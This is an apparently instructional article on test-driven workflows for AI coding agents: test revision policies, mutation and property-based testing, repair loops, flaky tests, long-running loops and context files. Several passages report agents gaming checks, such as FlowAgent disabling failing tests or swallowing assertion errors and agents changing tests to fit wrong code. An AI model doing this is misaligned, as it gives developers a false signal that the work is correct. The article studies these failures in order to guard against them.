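A failed test may itself be wrong, so the team has to decide whether the agent may correct it. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both policies on 455 tasks from eight Python projects. Each task was to write a missing function. Under both policies the agent wrote tests before the function. Under one, the first draft of the tests was final, and under the other, the agent could revise tests and code together for up to ten rounds. A third version of the agent wrote no tests and only reread its own code. A function counted as correct if it passed the project's existing tests, which the agent never saw.

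| Share of functions correct | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, agent rereads its code | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests frozen after the first draft | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Agent may revise the tests | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Frozen tests were slightly worse than no tests for two of the three models, probably because the draft tests contained mistakes and the agent could only change the code to fit them. Letting the agent revise the tests gave the best result for every model.

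Yu and colleagues found that in most failed tasks, the function passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. The code and the agent's tests agreed on the wrong behaviour, and extra rounds can't fix this because the agent has no failing test to work on. A more obvious danger is that an agent weakens a correct test to save wrong code. Such cases, together with those where the agent changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test, made up fewer than 10% of the failed tasks.

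No person had read any of these draft tests, so the result is a good argument against freezing an agent's first guess, but not against freezing a test that the owner has approved. A reasonable policy is to let the agent revise its tests until someone has compared them with the requirements, and to require approval for changes after that. The team can enforce this by write-protecting the test files, though an agent may still fit its code to the cases it can see.

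### Whether agents need to write tests at all

Many agents write tests without being told to, and it is natural to assume that this helps them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, checked this in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in Python projects. The benchmark has its own tests for judging the final code. The researchers used a simple harness that recommended testing edge cases but left the decision to the model. They first analysed 3,000 runs, one for each of six models on each problem:

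| Model | Runs in which it wrote test files | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but solved nearly as many problems as the top models. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the value of tests. Each model wrote tests at fairly similar rates for the problems it solved and those it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrote them for 84.9% of solved problems and 79.7% of unsolved ones. Agents ran their new tests more often on unsolved problems, an average of 6.45 times against 4.82 on solved ones, presumably because harder problems take more attempts.

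Much of the agents' test code printed values instead of checking them. In all five models with enough test files to compare, print commands outnumbered assertions. On solved problems, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print commands and 5 assertions. It often used the test file to see what the program does, as a programmer might when investigating a bug.

For the other 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi and DeepSeek to write none. GPT-5.2 started writing tests on 93.2% of the problems and solved 359 of 500, as many as before. It solved 27 problems it had previously failed, and failed 27 it had previously solved. The number solved fell from 371 to 366 for Gemini, from 317 to 304 for Kimi and from 300 to 291 for DeepSeek. None of these differences was statistically significant.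 Without new test files, Kimi processed 49.0% fewer input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and DeepSeek 32.9% fewer.

The tests may still have been useful. Each problem had only one run under each set of instructions, and the results for Kimi are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly on the command line. Newer models have since replaced all six and may write better tests.

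The study is even weaker evidence about tests that people supply, because those tests can add information the agent lacks, such as the owner's decision in the last-minute coupon test. A test the agent writes itself contains only its existing understanding of the task. The number of solved problems also does not measure how useful a test file is after the run, when it can catch regressions.

### Planting faults: mutation testing

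Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes a small change to the code, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, it has survived. Suppose that the agent has written this check for the coupon:

```python
if last_day and now.astimezone(NY).date() > last_day:
    return total
```

The three coupon tests give these results:

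| Mutant | What happens to SPRING10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | It stops working a day early | Killed by the last-minute test |
| `>` becomes `<` | It works on and after its last day, but not before | Killed by the midnight test |
| `>` becomes `!=` | It works only on its last day | Survives |

The mutant survives because no test uses the coupon on an ordinary day before 30 June. A fourth test, dated 1 June, would kill it. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that uses surviving mutants to instruct an agent. The agent should add tests if none runs the changed line, and strengthen the assertions if tests run the line but still pass. The coupon is an exception to the second rule because its assertions are already exact and only a date is missing.

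*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes mutation testing as especially important when a single agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the tests. Tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray create the mutants automatically for Python code. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can detect them. For example, changing "if the discount is greater than zero, subtract it" to "greater than or equal to zero" has no effect, because subtracting zero changes nothing.

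There is no agreed pass mark for a mutation score, the share of planted faults that tests catch. When Leith planted faults in the lines that had changed along with each test, the Claude-written tool's tests caught 53.2%, compared with 48.0% for Django's tests and 45.0% for those of Pandas. Leith also cites research showing that, among test suites of the same size, the score only weakly predicts how well they detect real faults. A low score is still useful for deciding which tests to read. Of the 42 lowest-scoring tests in the Claude-written tool, 5 were defective, while none of the 25 highest-scoring tests were.

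Agents can use the surviving mutants as a list of what still needs testing. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for four Python modules, then passed the survivors to a "critic" that wrote tests to kill them. With the same model as critic, the extra rounds killed an average of 78% of the survivors. In an earlier experiment on a module of the idna package, a single attempt killed 123 of 187 mutants for $0.12, and a run with the critic killed all 187 for $0.65. A critic from another provider, GPT-5.6 Terra, killed 18 percentage points more of the survivors than the same-model critic and cost less. But much of that advantage came from one run, and some of it came from technical failures on one side, such as truncated replies, so it's too early to conclude that a different model makes a better critic.

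Otterson's loop also discards every new test that fails on the unmodified code. This removes tests with wrong expectations, 19 of them in the earlier experiment, but it relies on the code being correct. If the coupon-expiry code used UTC, the loop would discard the last-minute test and keep any test that confirms the early expiry. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the current behaviour, so someone still has to compare that behaviour with the requirement.

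*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that uses mutants to generate tests for risky changes just before they go into production. If a test suggests that behaviour has changed, an engineer only has to confirm whether the change was intended. Automatic filters cut the number of alarms that people had to review by 70%, and the system has stopped severe bugs from reaching Meta's code.

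### Stating a rule: property-based testing

The coupon tests are examples, each with one input and one expected price. A property-based test states a rule, and a tool generates the inputs. One rule for the shop is that a customer never gets a lower price by waiting. With Hypothesis, a tool for Python, it looks like this:

```python
moments = st.datetimes(datetime(2026, 6, 28), datetime(2026, 7, 3),
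                       timezones=st.just(NY))

@given(total=st.integers(0, 100_000), a=moments, b=moments)
def test_waiting_never_lowers_the_price(total, a, b):
    early, late = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    assert (apply_coupon(total, "SPRING10", now=early)
            <= apply_coupon(total, "SPRING10", now=late))
```

Hypothesis tries 100 combinations by default. If one breaks the rule, it searches for a simpler combination that also breaks it and reports that. The test would almost certainly catch the `!=` mutant, which charges the full price on 29 June and less on 30 June, even if nobody had thought of testing 29 June.

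A rule usually covers only part of the requirement. This one also holds if the coupon never expires, so the shop still needs its examples. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a sorting function. A test that the output is in order passes even if the function has lost some of the numbers. Rules can also add little when the examples are already good. For one module in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), the rules killed 18 of 19 mutants and the examples killed 17.

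Finding good rules used to be the hard part, but agents can now do much of it. Naziri and colleagues used an agent called Agentic-PBT on ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Others had independently reported 44 of those bugs. Maintainers have so far confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3. The researchers chose which reports to file, so the agent's raw output contains more false alarms. In the tool's original evaluation in 2025, its developers reviewed 50 of the more promising alarms and judged 28 to be real bugs.

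Agentic-PBT takes its rules from the code and the documentation around it. For new software that an agent has just written, this leads back to the problem of tests that copy the code's mistakes. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, had Claude Opus 5 write down rules from the spec before it opened the code. It then read the code to find inputs that might break them, and could add further rules. They compared this with an agent that saw only the code, on 25 applications that agents had built from requirements documents:

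| | Rules from the spec first | Rules from the code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |

A separate agent judged whether the failures were real bugs. It also ran on Claude Opus 5 but did not know which method had produced each test. The researchers checked a sample of 25 themselves. The methods found similar numbers of bugs but often different ones. Starting from the spec more often revealed wrong calculations and steps that left the application in a wrong state, while starting from the code more often revealed crashes and other trouble with malformed or extreme input. In the shop, the spec would lead to a test of a cart that expires before payment, and the code to a test of a negative order total.

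The advantage depends on what the spec contains. Shukla and colleagues repeated the comparison on established Python libraries with planted bugs, where both agents had the same documentation of individual functions. The two methods overlapped on 84% of the bugs they found in the libraries, compared with 41% in the applications.

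## Running the tests and feeding failures back

Before a repair loop starts, the team decides which tests run, what the failure report contains, how many rounds the agent gets and what happens when they run out. In the following pseudocode, the comments mark these four settings:

```python
broken_before = failures(old_tests)      # before the agent edits anything
best, log = None, []

for attempt in range(MAX_ROUNDS):        # setting: number of rounds
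    agent.edit(requirement, log)         # writes the code, later repairs it
    tests = new_tests + at_risk(old_tests)        # setting: which tests
    failed = failures(tests) - broken_before
    if not failed:                       # now run everything once
        failed = failures(new_tests + old_tests) - broken_before
    if not failed:
        return "ready for review"
    log.append(failure_report(failed))   # setting: what the agent learns
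    best = better_of(best, current_version())

hand_to_developer(best, log)             # setting: what happens at the end
```

Here `failures` runs a group of tests and returns those that failed. The first line records which old tests were already failing, so that the agent doesn't spend rounds on bugs that existed before it started. The log holds every earlier report, which helps the agent avoid repeating a failed repair. The shorter loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) keeps a similar log and escalates the problem when the attempts run out.

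The loop tests every edit, including the last one. Agents that control their own testing sometimes skip testing the last edit. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted wrong code. In 15 of them, the agent had changed the code after its last test.

*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, which Google uses on its own code to repair proposed changes that fail tests in CI. It skips known flaky tests and tests that were failing before the change. The agent receives the test logs, the description of the change and the edited lines, and it can make up to 100 tool calls in 30 minutes. The time limit is based on how soon developers edit the change again after a failure. Half do so within about 27 minutes, and FlowAgent then discards its repair as out of date. Before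 anyone sees a repair, the harness checks that the agent ran the tests in its last cycle, and runs them itself if the agent didn't.

Three experienced developers judged 131 of 195 sample repairs correct (67%). In production, developers applied a repair on 28,554 of the 295,508 changes for which FlowAgent offered one. Many never opened the suggestion. Some repairs passed only because the agent had disabled the failing test or wrapped its assertion in code that ignored the error. FlowAgent is allowed to edit tests because a deliberate change in behaviour can make a test outdated, and its prompt mentions updating expected values.

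### One failed round

Suppose that the agent's first version of the coupon check uses UTC:

```python
if last_day and now.astimezone(UTC).date() > last_day:
    return total
```

Two of the three coupon tests pass. For the third, pytest prints something like this, in shortened form:

```
FAILED test_coupon_works_until_its_last_day_ends
assert 5000 == 4500
  where 5000 = apply_coupon(5000, 'SPRING10', now=30 June 23:59, New York)
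```

The agent can work out from the input and the two values that it is already 1 July in UTC. It checks requirement 4, replaces `UTC` with `NY` and requests another run. The coupon tests pass, the harness runs the rest of the suite, and the change is ready for review.

A worse repair would be to add a day to the expiry date. The last-minute test would then pass, but the midnight test would fail because SPRING10 would still work on 1 July. The agent would get a second report and could try again. A subtler mistake would be to subtract four hours from the UTC time. All three tests would pass because New York is four hours behind UTC in summer. In winter the difference is five hours, so coupons would expire at 11 p.m. The agent would get no report of this error unless someone added a test dated in January.

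### Reporting failures from a web page

Pytest reports the failures in the coupon tests. For a web application, a person normally clicks through the pages, notices what is wrong and describes it to the agent. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TDDev, a tool built to automate this work, and uses it to compare ways of running the repair loop.

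TDDev first has a model list the distinct behaviours that a request implies and write one acceptance test for each. Each test consists of a feature, steps and a result visible to the user. The user reviews the tests before coding starts. Across 101 applications, the generated tests covered 575 of 647 human-written reference tests, or 88.9%. Many of the missed tests involved details not stated in the request, such as a confirmation message.

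A second agent runs the tests in a browser. Ordinary test scripts need the names of buttons in advance, but these can differ each time an agent builds the application. TDDev's tester therefore reads a structured text version of the current page, chooses one action, looks at the result and continues until it can give a verdict of pass, fail or partial. In a trial on ten tiny applications, each in a correct and a broken version, it rejected the broken version in all 20 checks but also rejected the correct version in 5 of 20. In one of those 5, the test mentioned an "add" button that the page labelled "+".

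If a test doesn't pass, TDDev turns the tester's record into a short report. For the shop, such a report might read:

- **Feature:** expired coupon
- **Failed at:** looking for the expiry message after entering SPRING10
- **Observation:** the total stayed at $50.00, but no message appeared
- **Steps completed:** added an item to the basket, opened the checkout, entered the code

This feedback shows the agent that the calculation works but the message is missing. If it had been given only "The coupon test failed", it would have had to search for the problem.

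### Three ways to run the loop

Liang and colleagues compared three strategies on 20 applications chosen at random from a benchmark. Under Incremental, the harness assigns one feature at a time and allows five rounds for it. Each round also reruns the tests of earlier features. Under Whole-Project, the agent builds the entire application first, and the harness then runs all the tests for up to five rounds. Under Agentic, the agent has the testing tools and decides for itself when to use them. The table gives the share of tests each finished application passed on average, with a partial pass counting as half:

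| Strategy | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen3.5, testing its own work | Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 67.8% | 65.1% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Incremental | 84.6% | 86.6% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
| Whole-Project | 83.2% | 80.9% | 70.6% | 81.8% |
| Agentic | 91.5% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 84.4% |

With a minimal harness, Sonnet gained between 15.5 and 23.7 percentage points, and MiniMax between 15.8 and 22.3. With OpenCode, a full-featured harness, MiniMax started at 72.0% and still gained about 17 points under every strategy.

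The loop in this experiment used the benchmark's human-written tests, converted to TDDev's format, and the final scores came from the same tests. The gains therefore show that the loop helps an agent repair failures it can see, but not whether the applications also improved in cases that no test covered. The figures are also imprecise because the experiment included only 20 applications. For Sonnet without a loop, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 77%.

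### How many rounds to allow

For Whole-Project, Liang and colleagues also recorded the score at each test run. The first run comes after the initial build, before any repair. Each model's own tester gave these scores, so they can be compared within a model's row but not between models.

| Test run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Applications whose score fell between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 72.4% | 79.4% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 7 of 20 |
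| MiniMax-M3 | 69.4% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 14 of 20 |

Sonnet gained 18.2 points from the first two repairs and only 2.3 from the next two. MiniMax reached its best score at the third run and then declined. Repairs to shared code, such as navigation or filtering, sometimes broke features that had worked. Some of the drops may also be errors by the tester, which occasionally rejects correct work. The pseudocode saves the best version so far because the last version isn't always the best.

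Extra rounds mostly add input tokens, because the harness keeps resending the code and the history. Input made up 96.3% of the tokens in the TDDev experiment. With Sonnet, Whole-Project used 1.5 million more tokens per application than no loop, Agentic used 4.0 million more, and Incremental used 4.3 million more. Agentic scored 8.3 points higher than Whole-Project and used about 2.5 million more tokens per application.

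At Google, FlowAgent used an average of 424,149 tokens per run. Most runs didn't lead to a repair that developers applied. The runs used 643 billion tokens in total, or about 22.5 million for each change on which developers applied a repair.

Three to five rounds seem a reasonable starting limit for a change as small as the coupon. Stopping when the agent makes no progress can end hopeless runs earlier. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives an example of a loop that ends on success, after two rounds without progress, or when the allowed turns run out. A developer who receives an unfinished change should also get the log. If the same test failed in every round while the agent tried sensible repairs, the test or the requirement may be wrong.

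### When the feedback is wrong

In the TDDev study, Qwen3.5, an openly available model, scored 75.0% without a feedback loop. When it also tested its own work, the Incremental strategy gave a small, statistically insignificant gain, and the other two strategies lowered its score. The records trace these results to false failure reports. The tester would find a button in the page's text, try to click it with an invalid command and report that the application had failed. In one case, the same mistake used up all five rounds. The coding agent then tried to fix code that already worked and sometimes broke it.

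Liang and colleagues repeated the runs with Sonnet as the tester. Qwen still wrote all the code:

| | Qwen3.5 as tester | Sonnet 4.6 as tester |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs reported as failed | 56.2% | 21.3% |
| Features abandoned | 48.8% | 12.1% |
| Accepted features that failed later | 47.6% | 14.7% |

All three strategies now improved on the version without a loop, by 6.8 to 9.4 points, but only Agentic's gain was statistically significant. Qwen could evidently repair the code when the reports were right. A team with a limited budget might therefore do better to spend it on the tester than on the coder.

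Flaky tests produce the same kind of false alarm in an ordinary test suite. Suppose the shop has 500 tests, and each fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs. The chance of at least one false failure in a given run is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Over five rounds, it rises to 92%. An agent that has just edited the coupon code might then see a report that the checkout page took too long to load, and change correct code while looking for a cause.

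The simplest defence is to rerun each failed test and report it only if it fails again. If the failures are independent, this cuts the 39% to 0.05%. They often aren't, because a slow server can make the same test fail twice in a row. Reruns can also hide real bugs that appear only occasionally, such as one that lets two customers redeem a single-use coupon at the same moment.

Little research directly examines how agents react to flaky tests. The TDDev runs provide similar evidence, because the faulty tester made tests of working features alternate between pass and fail, which led to needless repairs. Relying on the agent to recognise flaky tests is unlikely to be enough. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that language models without special training are poor at identifying flaky tests from the test's code alone. Some causes, such as missing clean-up, are visible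 only in the surrounding code. A record of past runs is better evidence, and FlowAgent uses Google's list of known flaky tests. But if the harness skips a flaky test completely, it also misses the real regressions that the test would have caught.

Agents add flaky tests too. Jhanglani and colleagues found more flaky patterns in agents' tests than in people's, partly because more of the agents' tests contained non-deterministic elements such as random values (5.2%, against 3.1%). *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests for database systems were often flakier than the existing ones. It recommends fixing existing flaky tests before having a model generate more, since a model given a flaky test as an example may copy the flaw.

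### Choosing which tests to run

In a small shop, the harness can run every test after every edit. In a large project this takes too long, and running only the tests next to the changed file misses code that depends on it indirectly. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, present a tool that shows the agent which tests an edit endangers. It reads Python code without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise which code. Each test then gets a score:

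score = 0.7 × weight of the type of link + 0.3 × confidence in the link

For an edit to `apply_coupon`, the tool's default values give:

| Test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests `apply_coupon` directly | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1.00 | 0.965 |
| Reaches it through another function | 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Only imports the same file | 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.45 | 0.485 |

By default, the tool selects at most 50 tests. The agent finds them in a text file, which comes with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

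Alonso and colleagues tried three set-ups on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. One used the default prompt, one added general instructions to practise TDD, and one combined TDD with the test map:

| | Default | TDD instructions | TDD and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Old tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one old test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

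A few patches account for most of the map's apparent success in the third row, and for most of the apparent harm from general advice. The fourth row shows that about a third of the patches broke something under every set-up, but the number of tests broken by the worst patches differed. Two patches from the default set-up account for 402 of its 562 broken tests. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests on one of those two problems and produced no patch for the other. Without these two problems, the rates for the default and the map are almost equal, at 1.8% and 1.7%. The high rate for the TDD instructions also comes mainly from four patches, which broke 683 of the 799 tests.

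The model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to run on consumer hardware with a small context window. Alonso and colleagues suspect that the long TDD instructions left too little room for code the model needed, which should matter less for today's leading models. The team ran no significance tests. In a second trial, with another small model on 25 problems, the tool raised the number of solved problems from 6 to 8, and no patch broke an old test with or without the tool. Showing the agent which tests to check is sensible and takes little effort, but these results don't establish how much it helps, and they are weak evidence that advice to practise TDD does harm.

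Any test selection method can miss a dependency. For example, a tool that only reads the code cannot detect dependencies that arise while the program runs. The pseudocode therefore runs the full suite once before marking a change as ready.

### Regressions over a long series of changes

A single change may break nothing and still make later changes harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from the histories of real Python projects, covering an average of 233 days and 71 commits per task. The agents start with the earlier version of the code and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent reads the failed tests and writes up to five requirements, a "programmer" agent implements them, and the harness runs the tests again.

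Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. This standard is strict, because a single broken test in one of 20 rounds counts as a regression, even if the next round fixes it. The study dates from March 2026, and each company's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones, so current models probably do better.

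Scores rose fastest in the first four rounds, as in the TDDev runs. Weaker models tended to use all 20 rounds without finishing. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, perhaps because the easy requirements were done and the models were working by trial and error.

Some damage appears only in later tasks. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a change to a library called parse_crontab. An agent's version passed the tests for its own task and the next one, but it fixed only the symptoms those tests covered. On a later task, 8 of 10 tests failed because some names were undefined in code unrelated to the task. When the agent started from the human developer's version, it solved that later task. The four-hour coupon repair would likewise pass every test until someone added a promotion that ends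 in winter.

### Loops that run for hours

Jobs such as adding a second currency to the whole shop can take an agent many hours and fill its context window several times. In July 2025, the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a simple way round this, the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering: Building Blocks, Adoption, and Impact*, reproduce its purest form, a single line of shell script:

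```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The script runs the agent in an endless loop, each time with the instructions in `PROMPT.md`. Each run starts with an empty context window, so old output can't crowd out the instructions. Only progress saved in files carries over to the next run. The instructions might be to take the next open task from `tasks.md`, implement it, run the tests and tick it off.

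The one-line Ralph loop never stops by itself, so later users added conditions. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses the loop to build programs from many repositories. An attempt succeeds only if the program builds as a self-contained file, runs without crashing and completes the part under study. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) adds gates that pause the loop when quality declines.

An agent that restarts with an empty context has to work out each time what is already done. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compared several kinds of loop on large tasks with many dependent parts. A Ralph loop, which restarts in this way, completed 7.84% of the tasks. Modes that keep a goal in force until the agent meets it completed 17.65% in Claude Code and 20.59% in Codex. Claude's dynamic workflows, which distribute the work among several agents, completed 24.11%. All four caused regressions. The set-ups differed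 in more than the type of loop, so the figures don't prove that restarting caused the Ralph loop's lower result.

When an outer loop kept returning Claude Opus 4.7 to its unfinished work, the share of completed tasks rose from 16.96% to 25.00%. Tests of the finished parts have to keep running throughout such a loop, since an agent that returns hours later may no longer have the requirements for its earlier work in context.

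There is little evidence from everyday use. Lulla and colleagues reviewed what practitioners had written about automatic agent loops and found large claims but no systematic evidence of benefits. The reported failures included endless repair loops and one loop that used about eight million tokens in 48 hours. They also searched 36,487 public repositories and confirmed such loops in 217. Most of these responded to events, typically by reviewing a new pull request, rather than writing code overnight. Loops on a developer's own computer don't show up in this search, so the true number is higher. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to pass the tests without meeting the requirement. On the SpecBench benchmark, the gap between passing the tests and meeting the requirement widened with longer search.

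### One agent or a separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues found that in 28.5% of the 249 failed runs mentioned above, the agent's code and its own tests shared an error or unchecked assumption. In 73.1%, the agent's tests left out relevant cases, and in 12.0% it explained away a failure or changed the test to fit the code. The tasks came from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a plate bends under a load. Wrong code in this field can easily produce plausible numbers.

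They then tried separate agents for coding and testing. The tester received the specification and a compiled version of each candidate, but not the source code. It wrote tests, kept them for later candidates, and sent the coder written comments with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester could approve a submission. The coder could run its own code at most three times before it had to hand over a candidate, which forced the two to interact. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) uses a similar division, with a testing agent that can inspect the application but not edit it.

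Each set-up attempted 17 tasks five times. Hamdi and colleagues used the results to estimate the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds (Pass@3) and the probability that all three do (Pass³). The two can differ widely. If three of the five attempts at a task succeed, any group of three contains at least one success, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible groups consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

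| Set-up | Pass@3 | Pass³ | Cost of all 85 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 96.5% | 77.1% | $38.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra codes, Claude Fable 5.1 tests | 97.6% | 88.8% | $65.72 |

The single agent almost always succeeded at least once, but it was less consistent, which matters to someone who runs an agent once and uses the result. In one run with the roles reversed, Fable's first candidate matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra then tested it with other shapes and loads, and it failed 7 of 15 tests. After two corrections, the code passed 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

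The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a second agent from other differences. Astra and Fable are different models from Opus 5, and neither was tested alone in a harness that let it run and revise its code. When they couldn't run code, their Pass³ scores were 68.8% and 79.4%, so part of the improvement may come from being able to run it. When they swapped roles, Pass³ was 84.7%, and the two pairings differed by four failed runs out of 85. Hamdi and colleagues call the test exploratory and recommend a comparison with equal computing budgets.

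A separate tester is easiest to justify where a mistake would be serious and hard to spot. In this study, a run with a separate tester cost about $0.77, compared with $0.45 for the single agent. For the coupon, it is probably enough to use a fresh session for the tests, the cheaper precaution from Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment.

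## Writing instructions the agent will follow

A spec describes one change, but some facts apply to every change in the shop, such as the command that runs the tests. The agent starts each session without knowing these facts, so developers can put them in a context file, a text file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start. Codex and many other agents read `AGENTS.md`, while Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research on GitHub projects in which context files were the most widely used of eight ways to configure an agent, and often the only one.

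Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how Claude Code combines several such files. It loads any organisation-wide file first, then the developer's personal file for all projects, then the project's shared file, and finally the developer's private notes on the project. Each file adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. Instruction files in subfolders load only when Claude reads something there. A team that uses several agents can keep its rules in `AGENTS.md` and import them by adding the line `@AGENTS.md` to `CLAUDE.md`.

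The harness sends the instruction file's text to the model as part of the conversation. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that Claude Code puts this text in a message directly after the system prompt, which holds the agent maker's instructions. A preamble tells the model to follow the file exactly. Codex sends a similar message without this emphasis. The model can still fail to follow the file. Anthropic describes the file as context, not enforced configuration, so a rule that must always hold also needs an automatic check.

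*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 2,300 context files. Of these, 69.9% contained implementation details, 67.7% described the architecture and 62.3% gave commands for building and running the software. Only 14.5% covered security, and the same share covered performance. In the paper's own collection, the median file had 638 words on 110 lines, and the longest had more than 16,000 words.

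### A short file for the coupon shop

The shop needs far less than that:

```markdown
- Run the tests with `uv run pytest`.
- Get the current time from `shop_now()` in `clock.py`. Never call
  `datetime.now()` or `date.today()` in any other file.
- Do not edit anything in `tests/approved/`.
- If an approved test contradicts the spec, stop and ask. Do not
  change the code to fit the test.
```

The first line saves the agent from guessing. Suppose the shop uses uv, a tool that runs Python programs with the library versions the project needs. An agent that runs plain `pytest` might see failures caused by the wrong library version and use its repair rounds on code that works.

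The second line contains the unusual convention, `shop_now()`, which returns the time in New York. Most Python code calls `datetime.now()`, so without this line an agent would probably do the same and could bring back the time-zone error. A single function is also easier to replace in tests than clock calls throughout the project.

The protected folder holds the tests the owner has approved, and the agent keeps its drafts elsewhere. The pilot by Qu and colleagues suggests that explicit limits like this one help.

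The last line covers conflicts that only the owner can resolve, such as a test that rejects SPRING10 on the morning of 30 June. It also makes clear that the tests are an aid and not the goal.

The five coupon requirements stay in the spec because they concern a single change. The file leaves out a map of the folders, because the agent can search them, and advice such as "write clean code", because nobody could check whether the agent followed it.

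An agent might follow all four lines and still calculate the discount wrongly. So whether agents follow instructions is a separate question from whether the instructions improve the result, and researchers have measured the two in different ways.

### How often agents follow instructions

Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of context files from public projects, along with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. The agents were GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The researchers measured compliance in three steps:

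1. **Selecting instructions.** A model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions and picked out 6,552 that prescribed a concrete action and that someone could verify from the changed files. A rule about naming methods qualifies. "Run the linter" doesn't, because running a linter (a program that checks code style) leaves no trace in the files.
2. **Writing checks.** For each instruction, a second model wrote ten scripts to check compliance and ten pairs of invented commits, in which one commit obeyed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them checks for 4,123 instructions.
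3. **Checking real commits.** Each script ran only on commits that touched a relevant type of file. For half of the instructions there were no such commits, which left 2,053.

Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every applicable commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. Small samples explain part of this split. The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 26.3% of instructions had just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, agents still followed 86.2% either every time or never.

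One of the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 67 measured what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example from the context file, such as a particular file name, as the only acceptable answer, so agents that complied in another way were marked as noncompliant. Other errors overstated compliance. Many scripts reported compliance unless they found a violation, and an agent may follow a convention because the existing code does, not because the context file requires it. The true share of ignored instructions could therefore be well above or below 37.3%.

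Agents followed instructions about testing at an average rate of 49.2%, compared with 63.6% for instructions about implementation details. This was the only difference between categories that remained significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. The average rates were lower for instructions about the development process, such as commit formats and branch names (34.0%), and about architecture (38.2%), but the study included only 50 process instructions and 40 architecture instructions.

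Copilot had a higher average (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) and Codex (51.2%). The agents worked on different projects with different instructions, so this doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions.

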